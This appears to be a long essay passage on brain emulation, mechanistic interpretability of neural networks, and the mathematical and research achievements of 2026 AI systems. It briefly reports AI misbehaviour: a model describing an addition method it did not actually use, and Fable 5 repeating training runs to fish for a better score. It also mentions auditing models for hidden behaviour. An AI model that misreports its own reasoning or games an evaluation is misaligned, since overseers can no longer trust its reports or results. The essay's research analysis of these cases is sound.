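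Within days, programmers were posting videos of simulated fly brains playing computer games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) examined these projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not really connect what the fly sees to how it moves. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single song and made little use of its eyes. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible control program on top of the fly's wiring, and that program produced most of the behavior.

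In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company that Shiu had joined, showed a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. But it can't learn or remember anything, because the simulation has no rules for changing the connections between neurons (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026).

*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes another virtual fly, which researchers from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented at a conference in November. They had linked each of its 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, some of the neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one in living flies. Activating these neurons while the fly walked straight made it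 turn. This is stronger evidence than a video of realistic walking, because a control program could produce such walking even if the virtual fly's neurons behaved quite differently from a real fly's.

### From a grain of cortex to a human brain

In 2025, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The map covers only 0.2 per cent of the brain, and researchers have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

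Zanichelli and colleagues use these figures in their assessment of brain emulation, which some people hope will lead to AI. They distinguish emulation from simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary might simulate her quite well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about. An emulation of her brain would either remember the holiday or know that it didn't, because it would work the way her brain does. By this standard, nobody has emulated any animal. Even the best models lack important features, such as realistic learning or the chemical signals that alter how neurons respond.

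Mapping the brain's wiring is getting cheaper. The worm's wiring diagram cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 for recent maps of young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's brain, with roughly 100 million neurons, would cost $10 billion, and mapping a human brain, with 86 billion, would cost $8.6 trillion. These estimates may be too low for current methods, since mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

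Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them, because the animal has to be alive. A dead brain can stay under the microscope for as long as the work takes. Researchers have recorded about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain at once, about half of the worm's neurons, and about 1 per cent of a mouse's. Most of these recordings are too slow to catch each time a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a mammal's whole brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then apply this to maps of larger brains.

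Computing power is less of an obstacle. Researchers have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, though the neurons were highly simplified and the connections were not those of any real person. It is still unclear how much biological detail an emulation needs, a question Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap also left open.

### Missing data, weak methods or the brain itself

For the worm, the most obvious obstacle is missing data. Its 40-year-old wiring diagram doesn't show how strong the connections are, which ones excite or inhibit, or which neurons communicate without any connection. When Randi and colleagues measured the signals directly, their predictions improved. Some researchers have proposed systematically activating every neuron in the worm to find out how each one responds to its inputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

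More data won't be enough if the methods are weak. Jonas and Kording had complete data about the chip and still learned little about how it works. Researchers explained the fly's compass with much less data, but they knew from theory what to look for. Nobody has an equally precise theory of how people understand a sentence or plan a journey, so for abilities like these the lack of theory may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of data.

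The brain itself could still be the main problem, though this is more likely for some brains than for others. Mineault notes that flies' brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what a mammal's cortex does. A map of one mouse's cortex therefore mixes the design common to all mice with whatever that mouse happened to learn. Even in worms, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two individuals of the same age. An explanation has to separate the differences that matter from those that don't, which will be much harder in an animal that learns a great deal.

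We would have good evidence that a brain is incomprehensible in principle only if researchers had complete data on a nervous system and still couldn't explain it with methods that had already worked on something like the chip. No one has complete data on any nervous system, so neuroscientists have so far shown only that whole brains are incomprehensible in practice.

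## How far trained neural networks have been explained

Anyone with a copy of a trained network has the kind of complete data that neuroscientists lack about brains. A researcher can read every weight, repeat a run exactly, switch one neuron off and on again, or make a thousand copies and damage each in a different place. Nobody chose the network's mechanism, because gradient descent, like natural selection, keeps whatever improves the score. Trained networks are therefore a strong test of Hillis's first claim.

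Trained networks differ from brains in two ways that should make them easier to explain. Their neurons add up inputs and apply a fixed rule, whereas living neurons also affect one another through diffusing chemicals. Training also usually ends before people start to use a network, so researchers can study a finished version, while a brain keeps changing. But brains evolved under pressure to save wiring, which favours modularity, and most networks are trained without that pressure. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so their internal concepts may match human words unusually well. Success in explaining them is therefore less encouraging about an octopus's brain than about a person's.

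### A network that adds by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains one small network almost as completely as the fly's compass has been explained. The network was trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37. People do the same with 12 when they work out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49.

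The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the other pairs almost perfectly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network places the numbers around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. With k = 14, each number sits 14/113 of a turn past the one before. Ignoring complete turns, 100 sits at 44/113 of a turn and 50 at 22/113. Adding the two angles gives 66/113, which is where 37 sits.

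The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add the angles directly. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c with a third:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a single circle with k = 14, however, the number 45 is next to the right answer, 37, and scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network output 45. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

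Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the network. If it is correct, the weights that turn the last layer of neurons into answers should consist of just ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Those ten patterns reproduce the weights with an error of under 0.55 per cent. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each based on a single circle, and the network got as many answers right as before.

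Next they removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five circles reduced its error by 70 per cent, apparently because the rest was noise. When they blocked all ten patterns, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

The explanation also let the researchers measure how much the network relied on the circles at each stage of training, including before the sudden improvement. The mechanism grew steadily between about the 1,400th pass and the 9,400th, while results on new pairs stayed poor. Those results improved only afterwards, as a training rule that favours small weights removed the memorised answers.

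This is a full explanation, but finding it took a lot of manual work for one network with one task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a network that does the same task by a different mechanism.

### A mechanism that looked hopeless

Networks can also learn to multiply with remainders, but for some time these networks seemed much harder to explain. Researchers who analysed them in the same way found nearly every frequency in use instead of a handful, so multiplication seemed to require a messier method.

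*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the analysis, which had used a mathematical transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clean groups. The network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Suppose the prime is 7. Dividing the successive powers of 3 by 7 leaves remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The number 2 is second on this list and 4 is fourth, so multiplying them means adding their positions and looking up the sixth entry, which is 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 2 × 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

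The earlier researchers had complete data, a tiny network and a worked explanation of a closely related network, but they still mistook a tidy mechanism for an untidy one. Hillis had less information when he read his sorting programs, so his failure to understand them may be equally weak evidence that they have no tidy mechanism.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

Language models are much larger, and they do many things at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They compare their work to biology because evolution and training are both simple processes that produce intricate results.

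Many of the model's neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. For a given prompt, they could then trace which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced its next word. They dropped the less important features and grouped the rest by hand.

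One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. Together the two routes form a feed-forward loop, the pattern that Alon found repeatedly in *E. coli*.

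To add 36 and 59, the model uses one route to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to work out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, so a language model's explanation of how it works is evidently not a reliable substitute for examining its internal computation.

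The features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" turned up in unexpected places. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, they helped the model predict the year, 1995. Replacing them with the features for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction to 1998. The addition features do well on the three criteria that *J-Space*, an online explainer, lists for judging a claim to have found a concept inside a model: a way to identify the concept, evidence that it affects the answer, and evidence that the model uses it in different contexts.

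Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of planning. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

These are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then revealed only a small part of what the model was doing. The imitation network makes errors that nobody can interpret. It also copies the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, without explaining it. In one example, the method missed an important step because it ran through attention.

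Experiments sometimes showed that an explanation was incomplete. For example, the model seems to treat names as unfamiliar by default and decline questions about them, unless features for a known person suppress this response. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model invented a sport for someone it had no information about. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to stop it from saying what Michael Jordan plays.

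Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of the model would need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This is close to what von Neumann suspected about the visual brain. Yet there is a short explanation of how the model answers the question about Dallas, and a person can check it. A system can be too complicated to describe in full even when many of the particular things it does can be explained briefly.

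### Whether each neuron has one job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers can study neurons directly and don't need to train a second network to untangle them. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

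Researchers had come to believe that single neurons mix unrelated concepts partly because of a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it arbitrary. He also found that design changes can make a network easier to understand. In an early image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to people. After he added ordinary improvements that engineers had developed for other reasons, at least 99 per cent did.

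He calls his view a working hypothesis and says the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One person might count that as a single job and another as three.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran a stricter test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested whether a short description of a neuron can predict what it does. AI agents wrote the descriptions for a related Qwen model. Given a description, another AI system could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced them with simulations based on the descriptions. For strong activity, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any such simulation could have repaired. They concede that some neurons mix unrelated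 concepts.

Another approach is to ask what a neuron adds to the model's output, regardless of what activates it. In one Llama model, a neuron becomes active for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread across neurons, since many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. So people can understand parts of a system even if it doesn't store each piece of knowledge in a separate place.

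Some of these parts form small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject, as in "the keys are". They also found small sets of neurons for the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. They could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

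An explanation made of legible neurons is still long if it needs too many of them. Tigges and colleagues reported that removing the weakest 92 per cent of their model's neuron activity on each word increased its error by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Reading 286,000 neuron labels at one per second would take more than three days without a break. inneratom-ai is preparing a separate test of Cammarata's 90 per cent.

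### Why a label is not an explanation

Labelling a network's neurons doesn't explain its behaviour, because an explanation has to show how the parts together produce that behaviour. Jonas and Kording could have accurately labelled many of their chip's transistors by how their activity varied with the brightness of the screen, but those labels would not have explained how the chip worked.

Another objection, made in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), is that the labels in Anthropic's tracing may reveal more about the people who wrote them than about the network. A feature is a pattern of numbers, which a researcher labels "Texas" after looking at some examples and deciding what they have in common. There may also be no single correct set of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that researchers can break down the same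 activity into features in more than one way, so finding one set doesn't establish that the network's mechanism consists of those parts.

A plausible result also doesn't prove that there was anything to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis identified regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem. Several popular methods produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have never learned anything. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to say how uncertain they are.

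Experiments that switch parts off also have weaknesses. Other parts of the network may take over the work, as in the Avida program with redundant instructions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a change that steers one model may fail in another, and that complex behaviour is hard to isolate because it develops over long stretches of text.

In the better studies, researchers answer the sceptics by testing their labels with experiments. If the "Texas" features had represented something else, replacing them with "California" features would hardly have made the model answer "Sacramento". Méloux and colleagues warn that causal experiments can mislead too, but a wrong label is much more likely to seem sensible than to lead to a correct prediction of the model's specific answer. The account of modular addition passed an even stricter test, because the researchers could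 replace most of the neurons with their own formulas.

Neuron labels also have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their labels and used them to change how models behaved. This worked about as well as methods that require extra training. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, so the labels were informative but incomplete.

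A harder test of an explanation is whether it can warn people about something they haven't seen. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to Goodfire's work by recalling that early researchers hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour, including in future models. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in situations unlike any in that text. Lindsey and colleagues say their own method would probably miss a dangerous computation, so a search that found nothing would reassure them only a little.

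The sceptics are therefore right that nobody has explained how a large language model works as a whole. But the findings also count against part of Hillis's argument, that a system nobody designed might have no parts a person could understand, because language models have many such parts. The rise from 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent exaggerates the progress, since the two figures come from different models and different standards. Even so, with better tools, researchers can now interpret much of what they could not in 2023. The larger obstacle now is combining the parts into an account that is both faithful and short.

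### Whether trained networks can explain brains

Some neuroscientists hope to use trained networks as stand-ins for brains. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a model of the mouse's visual cortex in *Nature*. They recorded neurons for about 900 minutes in total while eight mice watched film clips, and trained a network to predict each neuron's activity from the film. The model could predict responses to new films, and to moving dots and other patterns unlike its training films. The researchers could adapt it to a new mouse with a little extra data. They could also use the numbers the model had fitted to each neuron to help predict the neuron's type and some of its connections. They checked these predictions against the cubic-millimetre map of mouse cortex.

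Researchers can use a model like this to run experiments that would be too long for a live mouse. They can show the model millions of images, find the one that should excite a certain neuron most, and then show that image to a real animal. Edgar Walker and colleagues did this with an earlier model in 2019, and the images strongly excited the mice's neurons.

But the model has an enormous number of weights, and someone who can't explain the mouse's cortex may be equally unable to explain the model. Researchers often rank networks by how well they predict brain activity, and treat the best predictor as the best model of how people see. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions can come from the wrong mechanism, in which case researchers have replaced one system they don't understand with another.

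Suppose the round objects in a set of photographs are mostly smooth and the angular ones mostly rough. A network that detects only texture will then predict the activity of a brain region that detects only shape. More photographs of the same kind won't reveal the difference between them. An experimenter would have to separate the two properties, for example with a rough ball and a smooth cube. In experiments of this sort, many image networks relied on texture much more than people do. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, people still see a cat, but these networks often answer "elephant".

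The criticism is strong against anyone who treats a high score as an explanation, but weaker against using the network as an intermediate step. Researchers can take the network apart in ways that would kill a mouse, and interpretability has made doing so more productive since Bowers and colleagues wrote. Any mechanism they find in the network would be a new hypothesis about the mouse, much as the theorists' ring was a hypothesis about the fly.

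A mechanism found in a model of a mouse's neurons might well not exist in the mouse. Networks that do modular addition can reach the same answers by different mechanisms, so a model could correctly predict how a mouse's neurons respond to every film and still work differently inside. Building in the animal's real wiring, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly, narrows the possibilities, but Wang and colleagues did not do this for the mouse. To test whether a mechanism in their model also exists in a mouse, researchers would have to switch the corresponding neurons on and off in a living animal and check whether the others respond as the model predicts.

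## What the AI systems of 2026 show about building without understanding

Large language models have begun to solve mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades, yet nobody has explained how such a model works as a whole. Nobody has explained a mammal's brain either, so builders evidently needed neither explanation to make an intelligent machine. The models' success is the most direct evidence on Hillis's second claim.

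### Three old problems

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. A grid does better if the unit is a longer distance that occurs in many directions. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking a large grid until that distance is 1 gives nearly 8n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than grids of this kind.

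OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture. Mathematicians can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose symmetries produce many more differences of length one. For infinitely many values of n, its arrangements of n points have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. This makes no practical difference, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until there are about 3 × 10^21 points, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed gain in the exponent. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

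Another old question is how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Seven are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey found a set of 1,581 points that can't be coloured with four. OpenAI's AI-generated proof, which a computer has checked, shows that five are not enough either. The proof first shows that if five colours were enough, some five-colouring would be regular enough, in a certain weak sense, for each colour to have an area. It then shows that no such colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied colourings with areas before, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) that he had wrongly assumed a clever search had found a larger set of points.

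The third problem is to find the cheapest set of cables that links every town, given a list of possible cables and their prices. The best method that made no random choices took very slightly longer than a time proportional to the size of the problem, and for decades nobody could remove the excess. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that a model had produced their main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had then checked and simplified the argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who quotes them in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), adds that his wife had spent about two years on the problem.

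### What the builders understood

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI researchers have recently made progress by finding ways to "grow" AIs, after years of failing to understand intelligence. They contrast language models with Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote its code by hand and could say what each piece did.

It is fair to say that AI systems are grown, but the people who grow them can know a lot about how they work. Most language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues published in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For each word, a transformer scores other words for relevance by multiplying two lists of d numbers item by item and adding up the products. Vaswani and colleagues divided each score by √d to keep the scores from getting too large. If the numbers vary independently around zero and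 are typically about 1 in size, then when d is 64 the sum is typically about 8 in size, and dividing by √64 brings it back to about 1. Without the division, one word could by chance get thousands of times the weight of another, because the network weights each word in proportion to e^score, and e^8 is about 3,000. Training would have trouble correcting this. The designers could work this out without knowing what the scores would end up measuring.

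Builders also understood why networks with many layers used to learn badly. To calculate how to change each weight, a computer works backwards from the error, passing a signal from layer to layer. If the signal shrinks by a tenth at each layer, only 0.003 per cent of it is left after 100 layers, so the earliest layers barely learn. Builders solved this by adding shortcuts that carry the signal around each layer.

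They could even forecast how well a network would do before they trained it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L measures how badly a network predicts the next piece of text, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of pieces of text in its training data. The 1.69 is the team's estimate of the error that no network could remove, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion pieces of text, for which the formula gives 1.99. The team then used a similar amount of computing to train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. The formula gives 1.94 for this smaller model, which did beat Gopher on most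 tests.

This knowledge is useful, but nobody derived the exponents from a theory of language or thought. They are empirical, like a gardener's records of how much her beans yield with different amounts of fertiliser. The formula also doesn't predict which abilities a model with a given L will have.

Finally, builders knew what to train on. They used enormous amounts of human writing, and later rewarded models for answers that a person or a computer could check. So they understood far more than the people who hoped in the 1980s that a big enough network would start thinking by itself. But nearly all of this knowledge is about how to make a learner, which is what Turing thought the builder of a child machine would need to know.

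### What came from the brain

Builders did get some ideas from neuroscience. The artificial neuron goes back to McCulloch and Pitts, and in the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built networks of such neurons that learned by changing the strengths of their connections. Today's networks still use artificial neurons and learn by changing connection strengths, but they keep little else from biology.

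The design of vision networks draws more on neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at a certain angle in one small part of the view, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network that alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of neuron, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network by gradient descent to read handwritten digits from postcodes. This layout leaves far fewer weights to learn. Connecting every dot of a 100-by-100 picture to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million weights, whereas one edge detector that slides across the picture can have nine.

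This built-in layout helped most when pictures were scarce. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut pictures into squares and fed them to a transformer, which has much less of the layout built in. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. With enough data, it could learn much of what engineers had copied from the cat's visual system.

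Learning from reward came more from psychology than from neuroscience. In the 1980s Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on studies of how animals learn to expect food. In their method, a program keeps an estimate V(s) of how much future reward to expect in each situation s, and corrects it after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, γ makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The quantity in brackets is the surprise, which is positive if things went better than the program predicted. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain neurons in monkeys behave much like this quantity. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead of the juice, and their firing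 drops below its normal rate if the juice doesn't come. An idea from AI helped people explain part of a brain, which is encouraging for anyone who doubts Hillis's first claim.

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and colleagues argued that neuroscience has contributed more to AI. One of their examples was DeepMind's program for Atari games, which stored its past experiences and later relearned from them, much as the hippocampus seems to replay an animal's recent experiences. But two central ingredients of language models take very little from the brain. The usual training method requires sending errors backwards, and Francis Crick, who had turned from DNA to neuroscience, objected in 1989 that real neurons seem to have no way of doing this. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to translate sentences and didn't model it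 on any brain region.

We can't know whether anyone would have thought of neural networks without knowing about neurons. But most of what builders borrowed was known by the 1960s, long before anyone had a wiring diagram of even a worm. It concerned single neurons, a rough layout and the behaviour of animals in experiments, and none of it explained how a brain thinks. Hillis always allowed builders a few principles, so this much borrowing is consistent with his view.

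### Whether this is intelligence

Hillis predicted "an artificial intelligence", and people still disagree about whether anyone has built one. Turing proposed a test for this, and Jones and Bergen ran a version of it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A judge exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a certain kind of character, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, 56 per cent of the time.

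Turing was therefore right that a machine could do this, but he guessed that it would need only about 10^9 binary digits. Llama, at 16 digits per weight, takes up 6,500 times that number, and 65 times the top of Hillis's range for a human mind. A smaller model might also pass, though, and Llama stores far more facts than any person. A five-minute chat is not very demanding, so success at hard intellectual work is better evidence.

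Landgrebe and Smith complain that tests can be faulty, which is one reason to doubt such evidence, but in physics faulty tests have made models look worse than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that physicists checked six sets of problems by hand and found that most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong reflected errors in the marking, the official solutions or the questions. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one set rose from 47 to 79 per cent. The physicists also removed some questions, which could inflate a model's score, but they found the same pattern in all six sets.

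Another doubt is about originality. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said of the unit distance result that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says AIs can try all the known methods and keep going for longer on treacherous ground without being overwhelmed. Several experts thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights.

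This is a reasonable description of that result, but it would also fit a good deal of respected human mathematics. It fits the colouring proof less well. Gasarch calls that proof a clear case where searching had reached its limits and someone had to find a new approach. In November, Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems also proved, on the same day, a 1970s conjecture about the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent resembles the determinant but has only plus signs. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Large determinants are quick to compute, and the conjecture was that no comparably short formula-like procedure exists for permanents. Aaronson notes that both proofs are more direct than the route a long-running research programme had planned, though both end with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book.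 The models combined this trick with difficult new steps, as human mathematicians do.

The best case against calling these systems intelligent is that they lack abilities people use every day. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues divided human intelligence into ten broad abilities and tested models on each. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored under 60 per cent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn a job by doing it, as a person does.

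That gap has started to close. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three of the newest models improved substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, which no earlier model had done. But a board game is much simpler than a job. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

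The AI systems of 2026 are also weak at research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch asked models to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on powerful chips. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after a correction for its slowness. Even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

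Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training still failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. The agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These failures don't all count equally. Very few people could invent a new training method, so failing to invent one can't show that a system lacks intelligence. Ordinary office work is a fairer test because ordinary people can do it. The gaps may also close soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

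People have built intelligence if it means being able to solve hard and unfamiliar problems in many fields, but not if it means being able to do whatever a competent person can. Hillis's claim requires only the first ability, since he never said that the machine had to match people at everything. But no one has rebuilt *human* intelligence, because these systems learn differently from people and have different strengths and weaknesses.

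### The claim that building without understanding is impossible

Deutsch thought that programmers would first need a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations. They still have no such theory, yet models have produced proofs that nobody had thought of. He could reply that a proof is not an explanation. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it has no comparable way to check a new account of dark matter. Most of the striking successes so far are in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy.

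The unit distance result tests this reply. In a paper that accompanied the proof, the number theorist Thomas Bloom asked whether it had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has far more to offer geometers than they had suspected. But OpenAI acknowledges that the outside mathematicians' paper gives a much richer picture than the model's own solution, so people supplied part of the explanation. Deutsch's argument now supports only a doubt about how far such systems can go in sciences where nobody can score the answers.

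van Rooij and colleagues forecast that any AI of the next few decades would be a mere "decoy". This is hard to score, since nobody can list what people would do in every situation. But a machine that supplies the main ideas for a better algorithm is doing more than looking impressive, and the theorem behind the forecast did not apply to real systems in the first place.

### The claim that it is impractical

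Allen and Greaves thought that building software of this kind would require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. Neuroscience has been slow, as they predicted, but developers did not have to wait for it.

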